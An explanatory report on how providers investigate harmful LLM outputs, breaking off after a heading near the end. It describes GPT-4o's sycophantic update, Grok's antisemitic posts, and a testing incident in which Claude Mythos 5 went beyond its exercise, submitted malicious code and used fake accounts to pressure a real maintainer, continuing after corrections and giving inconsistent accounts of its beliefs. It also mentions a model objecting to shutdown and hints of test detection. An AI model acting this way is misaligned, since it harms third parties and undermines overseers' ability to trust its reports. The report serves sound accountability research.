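# Why companies struggle to explain or fix harmful outputs of large language models

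## What happens between a question and a harmful answer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and write the summaries that now appear above many search results. The provider is the company that builds the model or the product around it. Courts have begun to hold providers liable for what their models produce. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over search summaries that falsely tied two publishers to fraud. Someone had run the same search twice, six days apart, and the accusation appeared both times in different words.

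Harmful outputs fall into three kinds. The first is false statements about real people or firms, as in the Munich case. These do damage because they are wrong, which can be discovered only by checking the facts. The second is content that is unlawful whether or not it is accurate, such as sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere, and incitement to hatred, which is illegal in many countries. The third is dangerous advice or encouragement, which is harder to identify because the danger often depends on the reader. Encouraging a bold decision may be harmless to one user but disastrous for another who is in a mental health crisis.

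### From a prompt to a sampled word

Neural networks compute with numbers, so the software first splits the user's text, the prompt, into short chunks called tokens, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words and the rest fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, an initial, rough representation of the token's meaning.

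These lists pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred in current models. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, combines the results and passes new numbers to the next layer. Training sets the weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes for each prompt. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information between tokens, so "bank" has different activations after "river" than after "I deposited money at the".

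After the last layer, the model turns its activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, the words "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with smaller values spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the whole computation until the model produces a token that marks the end.

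In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a user asks a chatbot about Ada Orrowby, a dentist with no criminal record. The model has so far produced "Ada Orrowby is a dentist who was", and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The middle column of the table gives the probabilities the model computes for them.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Likely rest of the sentence |
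|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 60% | 50% | 43% | in Leeds |
| trained | 38% | 40% | 38% | in Manchester |
| convicted | 2% | 10% | 19% | of insurance fraud |

On average, one run in ten defames her. The weights and the activations up to the word "convicted" are the same in every run; only the random draw that selects the next word differs. Once the model generates "convicted", that word becomes part of the input, and the most probable continuation is a crime. An engineer who repeats the question ten times to check a complaint still has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing wrong.

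The other columns show the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Low temperatures make improbable tokens even less probable. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which would avoid the false statement about Orrowby, but anyone for whom the false statement is the most probable continuation would be defamed every time. Providers also exclude the least probable tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the sampling code for Claude typically keeps the top tokens that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. This removes gibberish but keeps a token with a 10% chance.

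Even at temperature zero, a model may not give the same answer twice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Providers can therefore offer repeatable answers, but these take longer to generate. In a separate speed test, the fixed version took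 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

### How training sets the odds

The probabilities come from the weights, which are set during training. Training begins with random weights and a stage called pretraining, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The network reads a passage and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Barolo reports that web pages account for 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, a training collection whose makers published its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the detailed make-up of their collections private.

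Pretraining makes text probable if it resembles the training text, so it favors truth or decency only as far as the training text has them. The resulting "base model" therefore tends to reproduce harmful and biased speech, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out. It also produces hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that where a model cannot tell incorrect statements from correct ones, ordinary statistical pressure in training will produce errors. For example, a model is likely to make false statements about a dentist who hardly appears on the web, because the training text contains many sentences about what happened to people and very little that would rule any of them out for her.

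Further training then turns the base model into one that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. It starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case ideal responses from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

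These later stages suppress much of what pretraining leaves behind, but they can also introduce unintended harms. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to approve of agreement, so training on their ratings encouraged it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar effect for false statements: most tests of models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who train for good scores end up with models that guess.

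### What the provider adds around the model

A chatbot consists of a model and other components that affect its answers. The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. It may also add retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model. Filters check the input and output, and user settings adapt the answers to the individual. Except for the filters, these all work by adding text to the model's input, which shifts the probabilities just as the user's own words do.

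A well-known example of a problem with instructions involves Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, which published a series of antisemitic posts in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update, live for 16 hours, had unexpectedly reactivated a set of outdated instructions. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) recounts other explanations. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, called the model too eager to please, which points to its training, while other people blamed the hateful web material it had learned from. These explanations are compatible, because instructions can only bring out text that the model's weights already make possible, and the weights come from training on data. One harmful output can thus have causes in several layers, and the provider has some choice about which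 of them to name.

Retrieval can fail in two ways. Sometimes the model accurately repeats bad material. Willison (2025) quotes xAI as saying that Grok, which has no surname, searched the web when asked for one and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". In other cases, the model adds harmful claims that are not in its sources. The Munich judges found that none of the pages linked in Google's summary connected the publishers with the other firms it named. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, adds that those firms were in fact shady and that Google planned to appeal. Even when a model is given a document, it may not base its answer on it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites experiments in which models judged whether a conclusion followed from a text partly by whether the conclusion had appeared in their pretraining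 data.

Filters are separate programs that check questions and answers. Full Fact says they range from simple rules to collections of smaller language models. They don't write any text, so they contribute to harm only by letting something through. Because of memory and other personal settings, two people who type the same question may send the model quite different text. ChatGPT, for example, can carry details from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI found cases in which this memory made ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

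### What "black box" means

Some faults in these products are ordinary software bugs. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers that run Claude. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the middle of the reply. The engineers identified the change, reversed it on September 2 and added a test for stray characters. Another bug from the same weeks was much harder to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually traced it to a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

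No such line produced the sentence about Ada Orrowby's conviction. The model's provider can read every weight and record every activation as the prompt runs. From these numbers, the provider can see that an enormous series of multiplications and additions ended in a probability of 10% for "convicted". This account of the computation is complete, but it gives Orrowby no reason that she or a judge could assess. The program holds only general instructions to multiply, add and pass the result on, and the same instructions produce harmless sentences. It contains no rule about dentists or fraud that an engineer could delete.

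A model is a black box in the sense that no one can explain its outputs in terms people understand, even though anyone can see the inputs and outputs and the provider can read all the numbers in between. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, contrasts this with a food delivery app, which lets users tip the driver because a programmer added that function. Generative AI systems, Amodei writes, are "grown more than they are built". Engineers can't inspect the network and read off what each part does, because most single neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, none of the AI companies disputes that the models are opaque in this way. Researchers have since made some progress. In a 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei reports that Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of features inside Claude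 that match ideas people recognise.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) goes too far in holding that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. The company reduced the model's flattery within days by changing the system prompt, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. To do that, it needed to know which update had caused the problem, but not which weights were responsible. However, restoring an earlier version works only if that version did not have the fault. A one-in-ten chance of calling a dentist a criminal may have been present since pretraining, in which case there would be no clean version to restore.

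## How does a company investigate an output after the event?

Suppose that Ada Orrowby, the invented dentist, sends the chatbot's provider a screenshot of the chatbot calling her a convicted fraudster. The engineers do not know whether the accusation came from the model's weights, a retrieved web page or something the user typed in an earlier conversation. Each source needs a different repair, so they must first find out what text the model received.

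### From the complaint to a cause

A screenshot rarely shows that text. Engineers need the log, a stored record of everything that went into the model: the system prompt, retrieved documents, remembered details and the user's words, along with the model version and sampling settings. Without a log, they can only guess at the input. Even complete logs can be hard to search. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a batch of relevant records that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

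Once the engineers have the log, they try to reproduce the output. Because sampling is random, they need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the Orrowby accusation at least once, since it appears in only one run in ten. To tell reliably whether a change has cut that rate from 10% to 5%, they need more than 400 runs with the change and as many without it.

Reruns can also show that the first interpretation of a log was wrong. In one incident that Anthropic studied, an internal research model broke into other people's systems but stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack. The log alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was.

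Next, the engineers remove or replace one part of the input at a time, keep the rest fixed and compare how often the output appears, a method called ablation. If the claim that Orrowby was convicted disappears when they remove a retrieved page about another dentist, that page contributed to it. If the model makes the accusation just as often without a system prompt, retrieval or memory, the fault is in its weights.

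Engineers learn little about why a model's weights make an answer likely by repeating one conversation. To find out, they group many conversations by product setting or model version and look for a group in which the output is unusually common. If the output is much more common in one version than in the version before it, that suggests a change made between the two is responsible. The provider knows what it changed in the training data, fine-tuning examples or reward signals, and can audit each change.

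These steps lead to explanations at three depths. A product-layer explanation identifies the instruction, document or piece of code that triggered the output. For Orrowby, it might be that retrieval fetched a page about a different dentist. A training-incentive explanation identifies what rewarded such answers during training, for instance a reward signal that gave no credit for "I don't know". The deepest kind describes the computation in the network, and would have to show which activations raised the probability of "convicted" after Orrowby's name and what those activations represent. Published investigations usually stop at the product layer or the training incentive. These are also the parts that a provider can change directly, so the provider has less reason to investigate further once the output has stopped.

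### Three explanations for Grok's posts

xAI's account of the antisemitic posts that Grok published in July 2025 stays at the product layer, where it is quite specific. The company dated the faulty code update to about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. Its staff noticed the posts the next morning and ran ablations to find which of the outdated instructions were responsible. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused, and the push to be engaging sometimes overrode its "core values". Engadget reports that the company removed the old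 code, restructured the system and began publishing the new system prompt on the software site GitHub.

Outsiders had already identified a different possible cause. xAI made some of Grok's instructions public, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that the company had changed them over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This instruction resembles the first of the three that xAI blamed, but xAI had added it separately and deliberately, before the faulty update.

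Both explanations could be true, since the new public line and the old hidden ones may have worked together. xAI could have separated their effects by running the same threads through Grok with only the public line, with only the three old lines, with both and with neither. Its statement mentions "multiple ablations and experiments" but gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether it ran this comparison. The answer affects how much xAI is to blame. If the posts appeared only when the old lines were present, the cause was an accident with its code, but if the public line was enough, the harm followed from an instruction the company had chosen.

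Elon Musk then offered a third explanation. In a July 12 post that Maginative reproduces, he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the trained model underneath the product. If he was right, removing three lines was at best a partial repair.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI repaired its flattering GPT-4o update before it could explain the model's behavior. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, finished it on Friday and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and it began repairs late that night. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed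 the fuller one that followed on May 2, comparing it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The second report is most useful for understanding why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI had run its automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, who did not cause this problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone.

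OpenAI weighed these impressions against the results of an A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. In hindsight, the test was unlikely to catch the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioral problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

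The case also shows a weakness in testing changes one at a time. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them. This update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. If the flattery came from the combination, no separate test could have revealed it. Testing every combination would mean training a model for each one, and there are eight combinations of three changes and 1,024 of ten. OpenAI therefore wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and it was still trying to fully understand what had gone wrong when it published the report.

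### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI gave a much more exact explanation of a harmless habit in its models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their answers, usually as metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, though it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

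A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split the traffic by setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language and delight in the strangeness of the world. "Nerdy" accounted for a far larger share of the goblin mentions than of ChatGPT's use.

| ChatGPT traffic | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions per response, compared with the ChatGPT average |
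|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy setting | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 times |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 times |

Dividing the first figure in the last column by the second shows that the rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as in all other traffic. If the models had simply copied an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. OpenAI could not tell from this split alone whether the cause was the Nerdy prompt or the training behind it, since a request for playful language might well produce some mentions of goblins. But the mentions had become more frequent from one release to the next, and the company suspected that training was amplifying them.

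To test this, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, so a difference in score could not simply reflect an easier question. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets, so OpenAI had been unintentionally rewarding the model for mentioning them.

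The other third of the mentions came from users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only together with the Nerdy prompt, so it measured how often the creatures appeared during training with and without that prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, but the rate without the prompt had started much lower, so other users still saw far fewer goblins. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from responses with the Nerdy prompt to those without it, probably helped by fine-tuning on text that earlier models had written. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

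OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in one version of GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and the company resorted to an instruction. Roth's *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins* quotes it as telling the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures. Wired revealed the instruction, and on April 29 OpenAI published its explanation, along with a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Users can therefore compare the model's behavior with and without it.

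The investigation connects an output to a training incentive with unusually good evidence, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than others. The audit shows directly that the reward favored creatures. The evidence that the habit spread to other settings is that two rates rose together, and OpenAI reports no experiment in which it trained the same model without the reward to check whether goblins still appeared. OpenAI also does not explain why a reward for nerdiness should favor goblins over other kinds of whimsy. Finding out would probably require examining the scoring network or the examples used to train it.

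OpenAI also had an advantage that a company investigating Orrowby's case would not have. "Goblin" is a rare word, so a company can use a program to count it across millions of answers and be fairly sure that a sudden rise is a fault. Counting false accusations is harder because many statements that someone was "convicted" are true, so someone has to check the facts about each person. Orrowby may also appear in only a handful of conversations. Even with a word that was easy to count, OpenAI withdrew the setting about four months after the first measurements.

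### Replaying an incident with new facts

Investigators who have no access to a model's training can still test an explanation by replaying the incident under altered conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident of its own. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on July 28, 2026. Models in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organizations. The models were running as agents, meaning that software carried out the commands they wrote.

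The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In one of them, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who runs it into accepting the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt did no real-world harm.

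In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" who were part of the exercise. The model may therefore have attacked because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model can take in only so much text, so during long tasks software periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 corrections, including that the account was much older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They restarted the model 25 times at each of nine levels of correction, from none to all 16, while a simulator without internet access answered its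 commands. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four of the corrections in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued to attack, or to prepare an attack, as often as before. With all 16 corrections, it did so in every run. Most runs stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and three of 25 still went ahead. The samples are small, so these rates are rough, and three in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

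Another result makes the mistaken-identity explanation look even weaker. In the runs with all 16 corrections, the researchers questioned the model after every step. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of the 25 runs the evidence it had collected during the attack suggested the maintainer was real. In these replays, at least, the stated belief seems to have followed the attack more than it caused it. The problem also appeared in 100 other simulated hacking exercises, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%.

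It is still unclear why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They call their evidence for this indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they could not verify, and on a simulator that some models recognized as a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never attacked in the replays. But its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its conduct, so the absence of attacks may reflect better behavior or just better detection of tests.

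Anthropic has the training records and the weights, and it tried all three depths in its September 2026 assessment of the four incidents. At the product layer, the cause was clear. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their prompts stated that they had no access. This explains how the models reached real systems but not why they kept attacking them. In July the company had said that its models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. In the September assessment, it regretted making such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when investigators questioned it about its incident, and it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the reply. A provider that asks its chatbot why it called Orrowby a fraudster would likewise get newly generated text, which may not match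 what happened in the network.

The model's activations "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic found examples of the same biased reasoning in the training records, but they had not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Adding more exercises in good conduct to the training reduced the biased reasoning. The company searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no definitive root cause of the behavior.

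## Can an output be traced to the training data that caused it?

Once the provider knows that the accusation against Ada Orrowby comes from the model's weights, it can look for the training data responsible. Data attribution means estimating which training examples made an output more likely. To do this, the provider estimates what would have happened if it had left one document out of the training data and changed nothing else. If the probability of "convicted" after Orrowby's name would have been 1% instead of 10%, that document caused most of the problem. If it would still have been 10%, the document made no difference, however closely its wording resembles the accusation.

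### Why retraining is unaffordable

A provider could test whether a document caused an output by training the model again without it, but the provider does not know which document to leave out. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so testing each one separately would take about 3.2 billion training runs.

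Training a few hundred models takes a lot of computing time, even when the models are small. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, trained 275 small models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 chips. Estimating the influence of the training sentences took only 190 hours, on less powerful chips.

A retrained model may also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing document, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in random order. Researchers therefore often average five or more models for each version of the data, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains. Even that may be far too few to show the effect of removing a single example. In a small-network experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), this effect became visible only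 when the researchers averaged a very large number of models.

### How influence functions work

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of leaving out a document without any retraining. For a document d and an output q, the score is:

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(d)

L is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left.

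1. ∇L(d) is the gradient of the document's loss. It contains one number per weight, which shows how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows which way the document pushed each of them.
2. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data holds a weight in place, and removing one document hardly moves it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's push into an estimate of how far the weights would move.
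3. ∇L(q) is the gradient of the output's loss. Multiplying by it shows how much that movement would change the probability of the output.

A positive score means the document made the output more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the output's loss if the document had been left out of training.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (3, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). The dot product of the gradients gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them, dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.3 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher.

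The formula assumes that training ended at a single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so researchers replace it with an approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add a small constant to the diagonal to make it invertible. The result estimates how the document would affect a model that stays close to its present weights, rather than the effect of full retraining.

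The other difficulty is size. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries. A common shortcut called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. Each training example also has a gradient as large as the model, so researchers compress the gradients or recompute them for each search.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The previous record was 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that had made a model likely to object to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words with the model's objection, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model,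 the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. That link is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers searched only a fraction of the training data and did not check their scores by retraining models.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The most accurate method so far, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), avoids the Hessian. It works backward through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's weighting would have altered the result. To test it on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, Ilyas and Engstrom left out a random 1% of the examples, retrained the model and compared the real losses with their predictions. The predictions were almost perfect, while older methods did no better than guessing.

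However, the method requires a separate pass through training for every output. Investigating a single complaint this way, across the whole training of a large commercial model, would cost several times as much as building the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by tracing combinations of outputs, but its largest language model had only 92 million weights.

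Other researchers have given up some accuracy to work with larger models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, store compressed gradients for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and reuse them for each new search. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, shrink each gradient of a 32-billion-weight model from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. Both teams could use retraining to check their scores only on small versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

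| Method | Largest language model | Cost | Correlation with actual retraining (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion weights | 3 to 5 training runs per output | 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion weights | 14 minutes per 1,000 outputs, once the gradients are stored | 0.34 on a model with 124 million weights; not measured at 70 billion |
| Heo and colleagues | 32 billion weights | 0.25 seconds per training example to store the gradients | Measured only on GPT-2 |

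A large provider would probably have enough computing power to produce such scores. At the speed that Heo and colleagues report, one chip would need about 25 years to process 3.2 billion documents, but 1,000 chips would need about nine days. This assumes that web documents take as long as the fine-tuning examples in their test. Checking whether the scores were right is the harder problem, because nobody could afford to do it.

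*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored all 365 million passages in a smaller pretraining collection, using a model with 8 billion weights. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper's method was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that stated a given fact.

### Searching for the same words

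OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, can search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds to find stretches of a model's answer that appear there word for word. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", for example, users could open a page containing those words and judge whether the page was reliable.

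This is a good way to find copied text, but a match does not show that a document caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn that matching documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. The model might have written the same sentence without any one of them, and a document can influence an answer without sharing its wording. Small changes to the text also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was ineffective on passages of code longer than 15 tokens after researchers renamed the variables and functions.

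The search also requires the complete training data. Outsiders can run it on OLMo because the Allen Institute publishes that data, but they cannot run it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies behind those products could run the search internally. OLMoTrace runs on one rented machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

### Why a false statement may have no culprit

If a web page falsely calls Orrowby a fraudster and the model repeats the claim, a text search may well find the page. A hallucination is harder to trace because the false statement may not appear in any document.

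Even the facts a model gets right often have no clear source in its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. It had learned about 660 of them. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model still got roughly 400 of the 660 right, presumably from related facts and general patterns.

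For the facts that did disappear, the researchers examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Some of the scores are probably misleading, because the method exaggerates the influence of very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But Grosse and colleagues, who studied much larger models, also found that influence was spread over many passages.

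Repetition makes the search harder still. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. This is partly because standard scores average over a whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few words that state the fact. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. But the test covered only facts that documents stated, and no document states Orrowby's conviction.

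Suppose the training data contains 40 accurate news reports about Adam Orrowby, an accountant convicted of insurance fraud. It also contains 5,000 accurate reports about dentists who committed the same crime, and one page from Ada Orrowby's practice, which says she is a dentist. The model has combined her surname, her profession and a crime that often appears near each of them. The table gives invented results for a provider that could retrain perfectly.

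| Left out of the training data | Probability of "convicted" after Ada Orrowby's name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One report about Adam | 9.9% |
| All 40 reports about Adam | 6% |
| All 40 reports and the 5,000 about other dentists | 3% |
| Only Ada's own page | 11% |

Every document is true, and none accuses Ada Orrowby of fraud. A text search would find "convicted of insurance fraud" in stories about other people and "Ada Orrowby is a dentist" on her own website. A perfect attribution method would return 40 small scores of similar size and thousands of smaller ones. If the probability of the false claim typically varied by one percentage point between training runs on identical data, confirming the effect of a single report would require training roughly 1,600 models with it and as many without it.

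Deleting the reports about Adam would leave most of the risk and remove information about a real conviction from the model. Deleting Ada's page would make the problem worse, because it is the only evidence about her. Other personal details could be wrong in the same way, and OpenAI could not name the source of a false birth date that ChatGPT gave.

### What attribution can find

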